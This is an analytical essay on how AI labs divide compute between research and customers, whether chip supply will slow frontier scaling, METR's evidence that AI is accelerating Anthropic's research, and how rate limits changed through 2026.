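Heim's figure of about 60% for research suggests that a lab which turns customers away usually has chips that could serve them. The newest figures for Anthropic support this, as Downing reported that most of its compute bill in the first half of 2026 went to research and development. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between research and customers in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024.

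| | Research and training | Serving customers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about 74% | about 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half | about half |
| Anthropic, 2025 | more than half | less than half |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | more than half | less than a third |

The 2024 percentages come from Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's spending on rented compute. Press reports of documents shown to investors gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. The research figure was one year's share of a cost that OpenAI spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which brought research to $2 billion and the total for research and training to $5 billion.

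Spreading the cost over three years instead lowers the share for customers only slightly, from 26% to 23%. The documents dated from September 2024 and relied on projections for the final quarter. They probably also left out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. At the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, this took about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI itself used. If OpenAI's own compute were split evenly between customers and other uses, counting Microsoft's would raise the share for customers from 50% to 60%.

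A lab that uses a third of its compute to serve customers could serve 50% more of them by moving over a quarter of its remaining compute. A lab with an even split between customers and research would have to move half of its research compute to do the same. On these figures, the sceptics' argument is therefore stronger against Anthropic than against OpenAI. Much of the research compute is also easier to divide than a single large training run. Epoch AI estimated that most of OpenAI's research and training compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to the final runs that produced its models.

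Labs do move chips between these uses. Rao said Anthropic may use the same chip to serve customers in the morning and to develop models in the afternoon or evening. It took the company years to learn to do this across Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Claude through their own clouds, and Anthropic may not control the chips they use for this. It may be unable to switch those chips to research when demand is low, so it has some reason to hold separate research capacity. Epoch AI estimated that these services took about 10% of Anthropic's compute in 2025.

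Rao said Anthropic holds meetings to decide how to divide its compute, and has set a minimum for model development that it will not go below, even if that makes it harder to serve customers. It also reserves compute for its own staff. If employees stopped using the company's models, he said, Anthropic could serve "billions of dollars of revenue" with that capacity. So by its finance chief's account, Anthropic was giving up sales it could have made with chips it already had.

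The host also asked what Anthropic would do if its compute doubled overnight. Rao said the company was short of compute for all its uses and would put the new chips to work very quickly, probably in about the same proportions as before. If less than a third of its compute goes to customers, that split would require more than three new chips for each one that serves them. An outsider who hears that a lab needs more compute to meet demand might not expect most of the new chips to go to other uses.

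The reply is that research eventually pays for itself. Rao said that serving a request brings Anthropic revenue right away, while work on a new model might bring it in six months later. He judges the company's spending by the return on all of its compute together. Anthropic had settled its deliveries for the first quarter of 2026 perhaps a year earlier and did not add much compute in those months, yet its run-rate revenue more than tripled. Rao credited better models and the products built around them. His account supports spending on research, but it also means that sales can grow very fast for a while without many more chips.

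Some research lets a lab serve more customers with its existing chips. Suppose a lab uses 30 chips for customers and 70 for research. It could move 10 research chips to customers and immediately serve a third more requests. But if keeping those 10 chips in research helps the lab cut the compute for each request by a third, the original 30 can serve 50% more. Rao said that each new version of Opus from 4 to 4.7 had been more efficient at processing tokens than the last. Efficiency gains also speed up training, because in one common method the model attempts many tasks and learns from the results, and each attempt is inference.

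A lab that cuts research can also fall behind. According to Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic plans to use its models to build better ones and argues that it will lose to its rivals if this fails. He blamed the company's slower third quarter partly on models that users disliked, a small example of how weaker models can hurt a lab. An outsider still can't tell from this how much research is enough. The last experiment a lab runs is presumably worth much less than the first, and a lab could give up some of its least promising work without losing its place at the frontier.

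The loss to a lab from keeping a chip in research depends on who else would use it. Turning away a customer who would pay per token loses revenue. If Anthropic was turning away such customers and would have earned its average return on them, it was forgoing more than $5 for each dollar of compute, and its research would have to be worth more than that to justify the decision. A subscriber who has reached a limit would pay nothing extra this month, so making them wait loses Anthropic only some goodwill and perhaps a later renewal. A lab can therefore be right to keep its chips in research even if thousands of its subscribers are frustrated.

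## The case that hardware will slow frontier scaling, and the reply from algorithmic progress

A lab whose compute quadruples every year can give more to both research and customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why that growth may not last. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the world as a whole, so part of their growth has come from taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share can't keep rising indefinitely.

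OpenAI's data centres could draw 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 and 1.9 GW two years later. Epoch AI estimates that its compute grew even faster, about fourfold a year, from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 1.7 million, because newer chips do more work per watt. Anthropic probably had a million or more by the end of 2025 and was catching up. The world's stock of AI chips tripled during that year.

| Developers, end of 2025 | Estimated share of the world's operating AI compute |
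|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10–15% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 15–20% |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 20–30% |
| Those three plus the frontier labs at Google and Meta | less than half |

Epoch AI calls these estimates more tentative than its usual work. The ranges are wide partly because nobody knows how long buyers take to install chips. The world had about 16 million H100-equivalents running if chips go into use three months after sale, or about 12 million if they take six months.

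Much of the remaining compute is used for other purposes. Google and Meta own about a third of the world total, but Google rents out a lot of its share, and Meta uses many of its chips to select posts and adverts for its users. Some of the rest is used by smaller developers, for open models, and in fields such as biology and robotics. Frontier labs could grow by taking over all of this compute.

### How long the headroom lasts

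Epoch AI's illustration starts with OpenAI and Anthropic at 20% of the total. Their compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, so their share rises by a factor of 4/3 each year. After *t* years it is

20% × (4/3)^*t*

which doubles in about two and a half years. The table sets the world's starting stock at 100 units.

| Year | World | The two labs | Labs' share of the total | Labs' share of that year's new chips |
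|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 20% | |
| 1 | 300 | 80 | 27% | 30% |
| 2 | 900 | 320 | 36% | 40% |
| 3 | 2,700 | 1,280 | 47% | 53% |
| 4 | 8,100 | 5,120 | 63% | 71% |
| 5 | 24,300 | 20,480 | 84% | 95% |

The shortage would begin well before the labs held all the chips. In the fifth year they would need 95% of new chips, and everyone else's stock would grow by only 28%, after nearly tripling in the first year.

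The growth rates look reasonable for 2026. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of the year, which Epoch AI takes to mean another fourfold rise in compute. But the result depends on the small gap between a lab's growth rate and the world's, both of which are large. OpenAI internally forecasts "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year from 2025. With the same yearly gain in work per watt, its compute would grow roughly 3.3-fold a year. If world compute grew threefold a year, a lab growing at that rate would take more than six years to double its share.

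The headroom could also run out sooner. If the five best-resourced developers together already hold 45% and all grow fourfold a year, they will reach 90% in about two and a half years.

The illustration treats the growth of the world's compute as fixed, but large orders from the labs may lead manufacturers to produce more, which would make the headroom last longer. Long-term contracts tie up much of the compute that other companies use, which makes it harder for the labs to obtain. But a lab can sometimes rent a competitor's chips, as Anthropic did with Colossus 1.

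Once the headroom is gone, the labs can keep quadrupling their compute each year only if the world's stock quadruples too. Epoch AI expects spending on AI chips and data centres to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. In 2025, the largest cloud companies raised their capital spending by about 70% and newly installed compute grew 2.7-fold, so each dollar bought about 1.6 times as much compute as the year before. If that improvement continued, spending would have to grow 2.5-fold a year for new installations to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would pass $6 trillion in 2029 and approach $100 trillion in 2032, roughly the world's current annual output.

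Chip performance per dollar has usually improved more slowly than that, by about 30% a year, and at that rate spending would have to triple annually. Epoch AI concludes that such growth is feasible only if AI starts to speed up the economy dramatically. Even if the money were available, factories and power supplies might not keep up.

Epoch AI does not predict that scaling will suddenly stop. Suppose the world's stock of AI compute has just tripled in a year to 100 units, 67 of them new. If spending then stays flat and each dollar buys 30% more compute every year, buyers add 87 units in the next year and 113 in the year after, so the stock triples again in two years instead of one. Labs could also keep training new models with the compute they had.

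### More capability from the same chips

People who expect progress to continue reply that better algorithms can replace hardware. If a new training method halves the compute needed for a given result, a lab gains as much as if it had doubled its chips.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured gains of this kind on a small scale. They took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of recipes and texts from different years, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year.

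Suppose a lab's compute grows fourfold a year and its methods become about 1.9 times as efficient each year. Effective compute, the product of the two, then grows about 7.5-fold a year. If compute growth fell to twofold, methods would have to become 3.8 times as efficient every year to keep effective compute growing at the same rate. Their efficiency would have to double about twice as often as before.

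These rates may not apply to frontier models, which labs train with millions of times more compute than Patel and Han used. Small models have little capacity and benefit a lot from carefully chosen text. Patel and Han think large models may do better with more text of lower average quality.

They also warn against seeing improvements in model design mainly as a way to save compute. Much of that research let labs use more compute, by keeping very large training runs from becoming unstable or running out of memory. Such improvements are worth little to a lab that can't get more chips.

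### Ideas and the compute to test them

Finding better algorithms also takes chips, because researchers usually have to train a model to test a new idea. The reply to Epoch AI therefore depends on how far extra research labour, from people or AI, can make up for a lack of research compute.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution. Suppose compute becomes 1% more expensive relative to researchers' wages, and a lab raises its ratio of researchers to compute to keep its costs down. If it raises the ratio by 2%, the elasticity is 2. If it raises the ratio by only 0.5%, because researchers are poor replacements for chips, the elasticity is 0.5.

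A standard formula shows why this matters. Let labour *L* and compute *K* both start at 1 and count equally:

research output = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

where σ is the elasticity. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *K*. The table shows what happens when a lab multiplies its labour but adds no compute for experiments. It ignores the chips that AI researchers would themselves run on.

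| Elasticity (σ) | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 100 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | 10 | none |
| 2 | 4.33 | 30.3 | none |

If the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labour is below one, the two are complements, and even an unlimited number of researchers would soon lack the compute to test their ideas. If it is above one, they are substitutes, and a lab with enough AI researchers could keep speeding up without new chips.

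Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They found that compute and labour are substitutes in their baseline model, but complements in a second model that allowed for the growing size of frontier models.

The two models use different measures of research compute. If a lab's research compute grows a hundredfold while the compute needed to train a frontier model grows fiftyfold, the lab has a hundred times as much compute for experiments but can run only twice as many at full size. The right measure depends on how well small experiments predict what will work in a large model, and data from four companies aren't enough to determine that.

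Small experiments sometimes miss algorithms whose benefits appear only at large scale. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), the researchers James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss such algorithms, including the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and mixture of experts (which uses only part of a model for each token). Automated researchers with small experiment budgets could easily reject similar ideas.

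Slower scaling would ease this problem a little. If frontier models stopped growing, the same research compute would allow more full-size tests than if they had kept growing.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Whitfill and Cunningham, 2026), by economists at METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, discusses a newer model of how AI could speed up its own development and whether that feedback could become self-sustaining. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were adding eight times as much code per day as before AI. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x*, Thomas Kwa (2026), also at METR, argues that under standard economic assumptions this makes an individual researcher more than twice as productive. Code is only one input to research, so an eightfold increase in code does not mean an eightfold increase in research output.

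### Faster progress at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence of how much AI can speed up a working lab. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

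The estimate changes a lot with the method. Other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that the lower figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others are.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. METR was explaining only why progress sped up, so this doesn't refute Epoch AI's argument. If Anthropic's training compute kept growing at its old rate, it could have contributed as much to progress as before without adding to the acceleration.

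Suppose the old pace of progress is 1 and the new pace is 1.9. Of that 0.9 increase, AI accounts for about 0.7 and other causes for about 0.2. If growth in training compute had produced half of the old pace and then stopped, the new pace would fall to 1.4. Progress would still be faster than before October 2025, as long as AI's contribution didn't depend on the missing chips.

It may well depend on them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a lab whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more compute for experiments. METR's statement was about the growth of training compute, so it doesn't rule this out. Tadepalli uses a model from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to

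labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

This model has an elasticity of one. If labour and compute grow by the same factor, labour accounts for 55% of the proportional gain. Multiplying this share by METR's 80% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI labour, which fits Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

Anthropic's accounts lend this some support. The company spent more on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 than it spent on cloud compute in all of 2025, and most of the 2026 spending went to research and development. But Anthropic's compute was already growing very fast before then. Compute for experiments could explain an acceleration only if it had grown faster than before, and the higher spending doesn't prove that it did.

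Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the evidence weakens the strongest claims about compute bottlenecks, because Anthropic had already roughly doubled its speed with more labour without hitting a limit. Davidson adds that compute could still become a bottleneck later, and considers this the most plausible version of the argument.

The equal-weights formula gives some idea of how much METR's result can rule out. AI's part of the acceleration multiplied the old pace by about 1.7. With an elasticity of 0.25, no amount of labour could have done that while compute stayed fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, about six times the labour would have been enough, but the lab would already be close to its ceiling of twice the old pace. With an elasticity of one, three times the labour would have been enough and there would be no ceiling. We therefore can't tell from a speed-up of this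 size whether Anthropic is about to reach a limit or has plenty of room left. If Tadepalli is right that compute grew as well, the speed-up is even weaker evidence of what labour can do alone.

Another objection is that AI assistance may not have been the main cause. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index had already begun to rise about 90% faster in April 2024. Around that time, labs began to build reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer and are trained with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error.

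nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short LessWrong posts begun in 2024, argues that the 2024 acceleration happened at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 was about the same size. The industry's best score didn't speed up twice. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have been later to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning.

This would fit METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR thought that factors other than AI had probably influenced the late-2025 acceleration. Switching to a new training method would still count as an algorithmic gain, but a lab can do it only once, so the acceleration would be much weaker evidence that AI researchers can keep making up for a lack of chips.

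Anthropic's safety policy also requires the company to separate the effect of AI from that of compute. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that one of the policy's thresholds applies when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

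Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Outsiders therefore know METR's judgement that AI caused most of the acceleration, but no published breakdown shows how much of Anthropic's progress came from better methods and how much from more chips.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

OpenAI's evidence is about pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token in a very large amount of text. Researchers measure its success by the loss, also called log-perplexity:

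loss = average of −ln *p*

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69.

In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on the same unseen sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

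Steady growth in hardware could not produce such a change. Loss usually follows a power law, so each fourfold increase in compute reduces it by less than the one before. Even if every fourfold increase reduced loss by the same amount, OpenAI would have had to increase its pretraining compute more than 16,000-fold (4^7) in a year to improve seven times as fast through hardware alone. This assumes that its pretraining compute grew fourfold a year until 2026.

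But OpenAI's pretraining compute probably did not grow steadily. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong reply to METR's analysis, gw (2026) says OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for the previous two years. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas it had accumulated, and then scaled up quickly with compute it had not been able to use well before. gw does not claim to know this happened, but thinks it should be the default explanation until there is a better one.

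The individual models fit this account. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4, which was nearly three years older. The improvement began with GPT-5.3.

If gw is right, the sudden fall in loss came from both ideas and hardware, and the published figures can't show how much each contributed. Part of the fall would be a one-time gain, since a lab can use up a backlog of ideas and spare compute only once. After that, OpenAI could still improve faster than it did in 2023–2025, but perhaps not seven times as fast.

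The measurements are also in doubt. Models divide text into tokens differently, and OpenAI changed its method between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. The change came two years before the break in the trend, so it could distort the earlier line more easily than the later one. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the whole graph's shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but adds that OpenAI admits its sample of unseen text was small.

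Loss also leaves out everything that a model learns after pretraining. Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) and stressed that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o only 127. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. A lab can therefore make a much better model without better pretraining, but it may still need more compute, because reinforcement learning uses chips too.

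So far, broad measures of capability have not sped up to match the faster fall in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested a possible reason on 5 December, which is that models may differ in how well they use additional output tokens. METR presented this as a hypothesis in a note that had received less review than its usual reports. Whatever the reason, models are not necessarily becoming more capable seven times as fast just because loss is falling seven times as fast.

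### The next year and the next decade

Even some people who expect slower progress now take the possibility of rapid acceleration seriously. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the AI researcher Ege Erdil gives 2040 as his median date for full automation. Yet he sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other researcher in the discussion, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil also expects AI to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store by the end of 2027.

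*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. That is compatible with Epoch AI's argument, because in its illustration the two labs do not reach 84% of the world's compute until the end of 2030. If AI research can sustain its own acceleration before then, the end of the headroom may matter little. If it can't, the labs will enter the 2030s with compute growing more slowly and much of the gain from reinforcement learning already made, which would make a date like Erdil's 2040 more plausible.

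## What rate limits show about capacity

The usage limits that AI companies set in 2025 and 2026 are documented in dated public records, whereas forecasts about the 2030s can't be tested yet. Companies can limit use for several reasons, some unrelated to a lack of chips. To tell these reasons apart, it helps to look at when the limits are tightest, which customers they affect, and whether they loosen when new capacity arrives.

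### How the limits work

Developers who build on a model send it requests from their own programs through an API. They pay per token and usually face two caps, one on requests per minute and one on tokens per minute. If the caps are 60 requests and 90,000 tokens, a program that sends 500-token questions reaches the request cap after only 30,000 tokens, while one that sends 30,000-token documents reaches the token cap with its third request. The service rejects anything above either cap, and the program has to wait and try again.

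An API rate limit doesn't show that the provider is short of chips. A provider can cap each customer's use so that one faulty program doesn't crowd out everyone else, and the caps together may allow far more use than its chips could supply. A change in the caps is therefore more informative about capacity than their existence.

Subscribers get usage allowances instead. *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (Vonk, 2026) describes two for Claude Code, which run independently. The first limits short bursts of heavy use within a five-hour window that opens with the user's first message. The second limits total weekly use and resets at a fixed time each week. OpenAI has used the same two kinds of limit for Codex and for Work, its tool for tasks such as building presentations.

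Suppose ten programmers start at 9 a.m. and each want 20 units of computing as soon as possible. Without a five-hour limit, the provider may have to supply all 200 units before 2 p.m. If each programmer is limited to 10 units per five hours, it supplies 100 before 2 p.m. and 100 afterwards, so it can use half as many chips. The programmers still get the same total, which only the weekly limit can reduce.

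OpenAI restored a five-hour limit for its $20 Plus plan in August 2026. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads product for ChatGPT and Codex, said the limit "allows us to smoothen the load on our compute" and keep the weekly allowance generous (Mendes, *OpenAI restores 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus users*). He also said new users were accidentally using up a week's allowance and getting confused.

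Companies can save compute in ways that users are less likely to notice. In August 2025, Plus subscribers could send GPT-5 up to 80 messages every three hours, after which ChatGPT switched them to the smaller GPT-5 mini, according to Neowin's *OpenAI announces ChatGPT changes following user feedback*. A company can also lower the default effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. If an answer takes 4,000 tokens of reasoning and 1,000 of text, halving the reasoning reduces the total from 5,000 to 3,000, so the same chips can produce about two-thirds more answers.

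A company can tighten a limit by changing how it counts usage. In November 2026, OpenAI emailed Codex users to say that it had undercounted usage from some requests to its newest models. Users now reach their limits sooner at the same price, and the email gave no figures (Gupta, 2026, *OpenAI fixed Codex's friendliest bug and the meter stays a black box*).

### Limits from August 2025 to December 2026

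Anthropic introduced Claude Code's weekly limit on 28 August 2025. That November, Google limited free access to Gemini 3 after a surge in demand, Tech Brew reported. In March 2026, Anthropic began using up subscribers' five-hour allowances faster on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. US Eastern time.

Anthropic also had service problems in the same month. Alderson, a software blogger, reproduced a status page showing that the API had been up 99.26% of the time over 30 days and Claude Code 99.68%. The API therefore had about five hours of problems and Claude Code a little over two, so developers who paid per token fared no better than subscribers. Anthropic temporarily removed some older models from Claude Code and turned off its prompt suggestions. Staff blamed growth that was "genuinely hard to forecast".

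In April OpenAI changed the Plus plan to allow more Codex sessions over the week but shorter ones on any day, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI Adds New $100/Month ChatGPT Subscription Tier for Heavier Codex Use* (2026). It also doubled the allowance on its new $100 plan until the end of May. The $200 plan had had the same increase since February, though OpenAI had never documented it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI employee tries to explain usage limits*.

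Anthropic tested removing Claude Code from its $20 plan for about 2% of new customers. Its head of growth said usage patterns had "changed fundamentally" since the company designed its plans, Nolan reported.

Anthropic loosened its limits in May and partly tightened them again in September. The table shows Claude Code's limits relative to their standard level in April 2026.

| Period in 2026 | Five-hour limit | Weekly limit |
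|---|---|---|
| April to 5 May | 100 (less at weekday peaks) | 100 |
| 6 to 12 May | 200 | 100 |
| 13 May to 13 September | 200 | 150 |
| From 14 September | 200 | 125 |

Anthropic announced the September change as a permanent 25% increase, but added in the same notice that this was 17% less than users were getting at the time (quoted in Reece, 2026).

OpenAI's limits changed more often. It dropped the five-hour limit for Plus on 13 July and restored it on 25 August, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI abruptly restores harsh 5-hour Codex and Work limits for ChatGPT Plus*. On 10 September, a week after launching Astra, it stopped selling new $200 subscriptions. Sottiaux said these subscriptions put the most strain on OpenAI's systems, according to *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups* (Osmonbekov, 2026). OpenAI had also paused Plus sign-ups in November 2023, after a surge in use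 that Sam Altman, its chief executive, said had "exceeded our capacity".

Other companies have turned new subscribers away. GitHub paused sign-ups for its coding assistant Copilot. The Chinese developer Moonshot stopped selling new consumer subscriptions on 19 July 2026, after demand for its Kimi K3 model reached the limit of what its chips could serve, according to *ChatGPT Pro 20X紧急停售，算力都拿去解千禧年难题了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网. Moonshot reserved its capacity for people who were already paying.

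OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) record that the $200 plan went back on sale on 29 September, alongside a new $500 plan. OpenAI told some existing $200 subscribers that it would cut their allowance in a month. McNeal's *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (2026) reports that OpenAI cancelled the cut on 29 October after complaints, and that Sottiaux announced the company was "doubling all usage limits" for its Pro plans.

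Subscribers to the $100 and $500 plans got twice their previous allowance, but many $200 subscribers got no increase. According to the release notes, $200 subscribers who had the old, higher allowance kept it, while those on the lower one had theirs doubled to match.

A day later Anthropic removed the five-hour limit for verified accounts on its own $200 plan, which it renamed Ultra. Weekly limits stayed the same, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026).

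OpenAI's latest change, which takes effect in December, will put ChatGPT, Work and Codex under a single allowance, counted in tokens rather than messages. Quick replies in Instant mode won't count toward it. OpenAI expects most users to reach their limits less often but hasn't published the size of the allowance (Keverenge, 2026, *ChatGPT and Codex will share usage limits for paid users*).

Overall, rate limits were looser in December 2026 than in April, with most of the easing in May and October. Claude Code subscribers had a higher weekly limit in December than in April, but a lower one than in August. OpenAI's Plus subscribers, who had been free of the five-hour limit until August, did not get the October increases.

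It is harder to say how much work users can do within these allowances. OpenAI says Astra can use up an allowance faster than its previous flagship model did, but a better model may also need fewer attempts to finish a task.

### The dispute over default effort

Anthropic and its critics agree that the company lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium on 4 March 2026, but they disagree about why. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said users had complained that Claude was using too many tokens per task. He also said a pop-up had told users about the change (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*).

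In a later engineering account, Anthropic said it made the change to reduce latency, the time users wait for an answer, and called the change the wrong trade-off. A spokesperson denied that the company degrades its models to better serve demand. Alderson nevertheless listed the lower default among Anthropic's steps to free up compute.

These explanations can all be true. Less reasoning gives users faster answers, uses up their allowances more slowly and frees up chips. Overloaded chips also slow answers down. If that is why Claude was slow, Anthropic lowered reasoning effort because of a shortage, even if the company was thinking only about waiting times.

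The denial also leaves open what counts as degrading a model. Anthropic could give customers worse answers without changing the model, by having it reason less. Claude Code users could turn the reasoning effort back up, but Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop app could not.

Users had trouble measuring the change. An analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, found that Claude had begun reading less code before editing it, and linked this to shallower reasoning. Cherny replied that some of the data had probably been misread, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the full reasoning but had not reduced it.

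Anthropic's account described two other mistakes. A bug introduced on 26 March made Claude Code repeatedly discard its earlier reasoning, which drained users' allowances faster than expected. A company trying to save compute is unlikely to have done this on purpose. On 16 April, however, Anthropic told the model to write no more than 25 words between tool calls, the steps in which it runs a command or opens a file. This limit would save tokens, but Anthropic withdrew it four days later because it made the code worse.

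Nolan reported that none of the three changes affected the API. We would expect this from a company short of chips, because it would limit its subscribers' usage first. But the changes were to Claude Code, so they might have left the API unaffected whatever the motive was.

In mid-April Cherny said Anthropic would test high effort as the default for business customers, even though this would use more tokens. The company had not yet announced its deal for Colossus 1, so it apparently had enough compute to consider the change for some customers. The episode shows that Anthropic wanted Claude Code to use fewer tokens in March, but it is weak evidence that a shortage was the reason.

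### New chips and higher limits in May 2026

The best test of the capacity explanation came on 6 May 2026, when Anthropic announced its deal for SpaceX's Colossus 1. Anthropic said the deal would give it more than 300 megawatts of new capacity "within the month". The same day, it doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits on its paid plans, ended the peak-hour reduction for Pro and Max subscribers, and considerably raised API limits for its Opus models. It attributed these changes to the SpaceX deal and other recent purchases of compute.

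The order in which Anthropic relaxed its subscriber limits fits a shortage of computing power at busy times. It first relaxed the two limits that most restrain use when chips are busiest. It left the weekly limit, which most controls what a subscriber costs over a month, unchanged for another week.

Losses on subscriptions would not explain this well, because renting more chips doesn't make heavy subscribers pay more. Such losses explain the higher API limits even less, since developers pay for every token.

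The new capacity was also plausibly enough to support doubled limits. Based on Epoch AI's estimate, Colossus 1 would have added very roughly a fifth to the compute Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Doubling a limit doesn't double use, because many subscribers never reach it.

Suppose 10 of 100 subscribers use their full allowance of 10 units and the other 90 use 2 units each, for a total of 280. If the limit doubles and the heaviest users use all of it, the total rises by 36% to 380. Anthropic also said the new capacity would directly benefit subscribers, so its capacity to serve customers may have grown by much more than a fifth.

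The timing weakens the test, because the higher limits took effect immediately while the chips were due over the following weeks. Anthropic either already had some spare capacity or was willing to accept a few weeks of strain because more chips were coming.

Anthropic also chose to raise the limits on the day of its developer conference. It may have had the capacity to do so earlier and waited for the event.

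Competition gave Anthropic another reason to be generous with its limits. OpenAI was offering double limits until the end of May, and had released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the day Anthropic published its account of what had gone wrong with Claude Code. Some users said they had already cancelled their Claude subscriptions.

Gergely asked in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, whether a lack of capacity had caused Anthropic's unpopular decisions that spring. Lowering the model's effort had reduced the load on Anthropic's chips, and removing Claude Code from cheap plans could look like another form of rate limiting. Competition could explain why Anthropic wanted to reverse such decisions, but the company would still have needed enough chips to handle the additional use.

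Doubling the five-hour limit lets subscribers use their weekly allowance faster but doesn't increase it. If a subscriber gets 10 units per five-hour window and 60 per week, six full windows use up the week's allowance. If the five-hour limit rises to 20, three windows are enough. The changes of 6 May therefore did little for people whose main problem was the weekly limit.

Anthropic raised the weekly limit by 50% on 13 May, but only as a promotion. Anthropic's *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026) shows that the increase applied only to Claude Code and excluded free users and businesses that pay by consumption. If Colossus 1 had ended the shortage for good, Anthropic could have made the increase permanent immediately. Instead it kept extending the promotion. Vonk reported that on 18 August Anthropic said it hoped to make the increase permanent but warned that strong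 demand might make capacity tight in the coming weeks. It eventually kept half of the increase.

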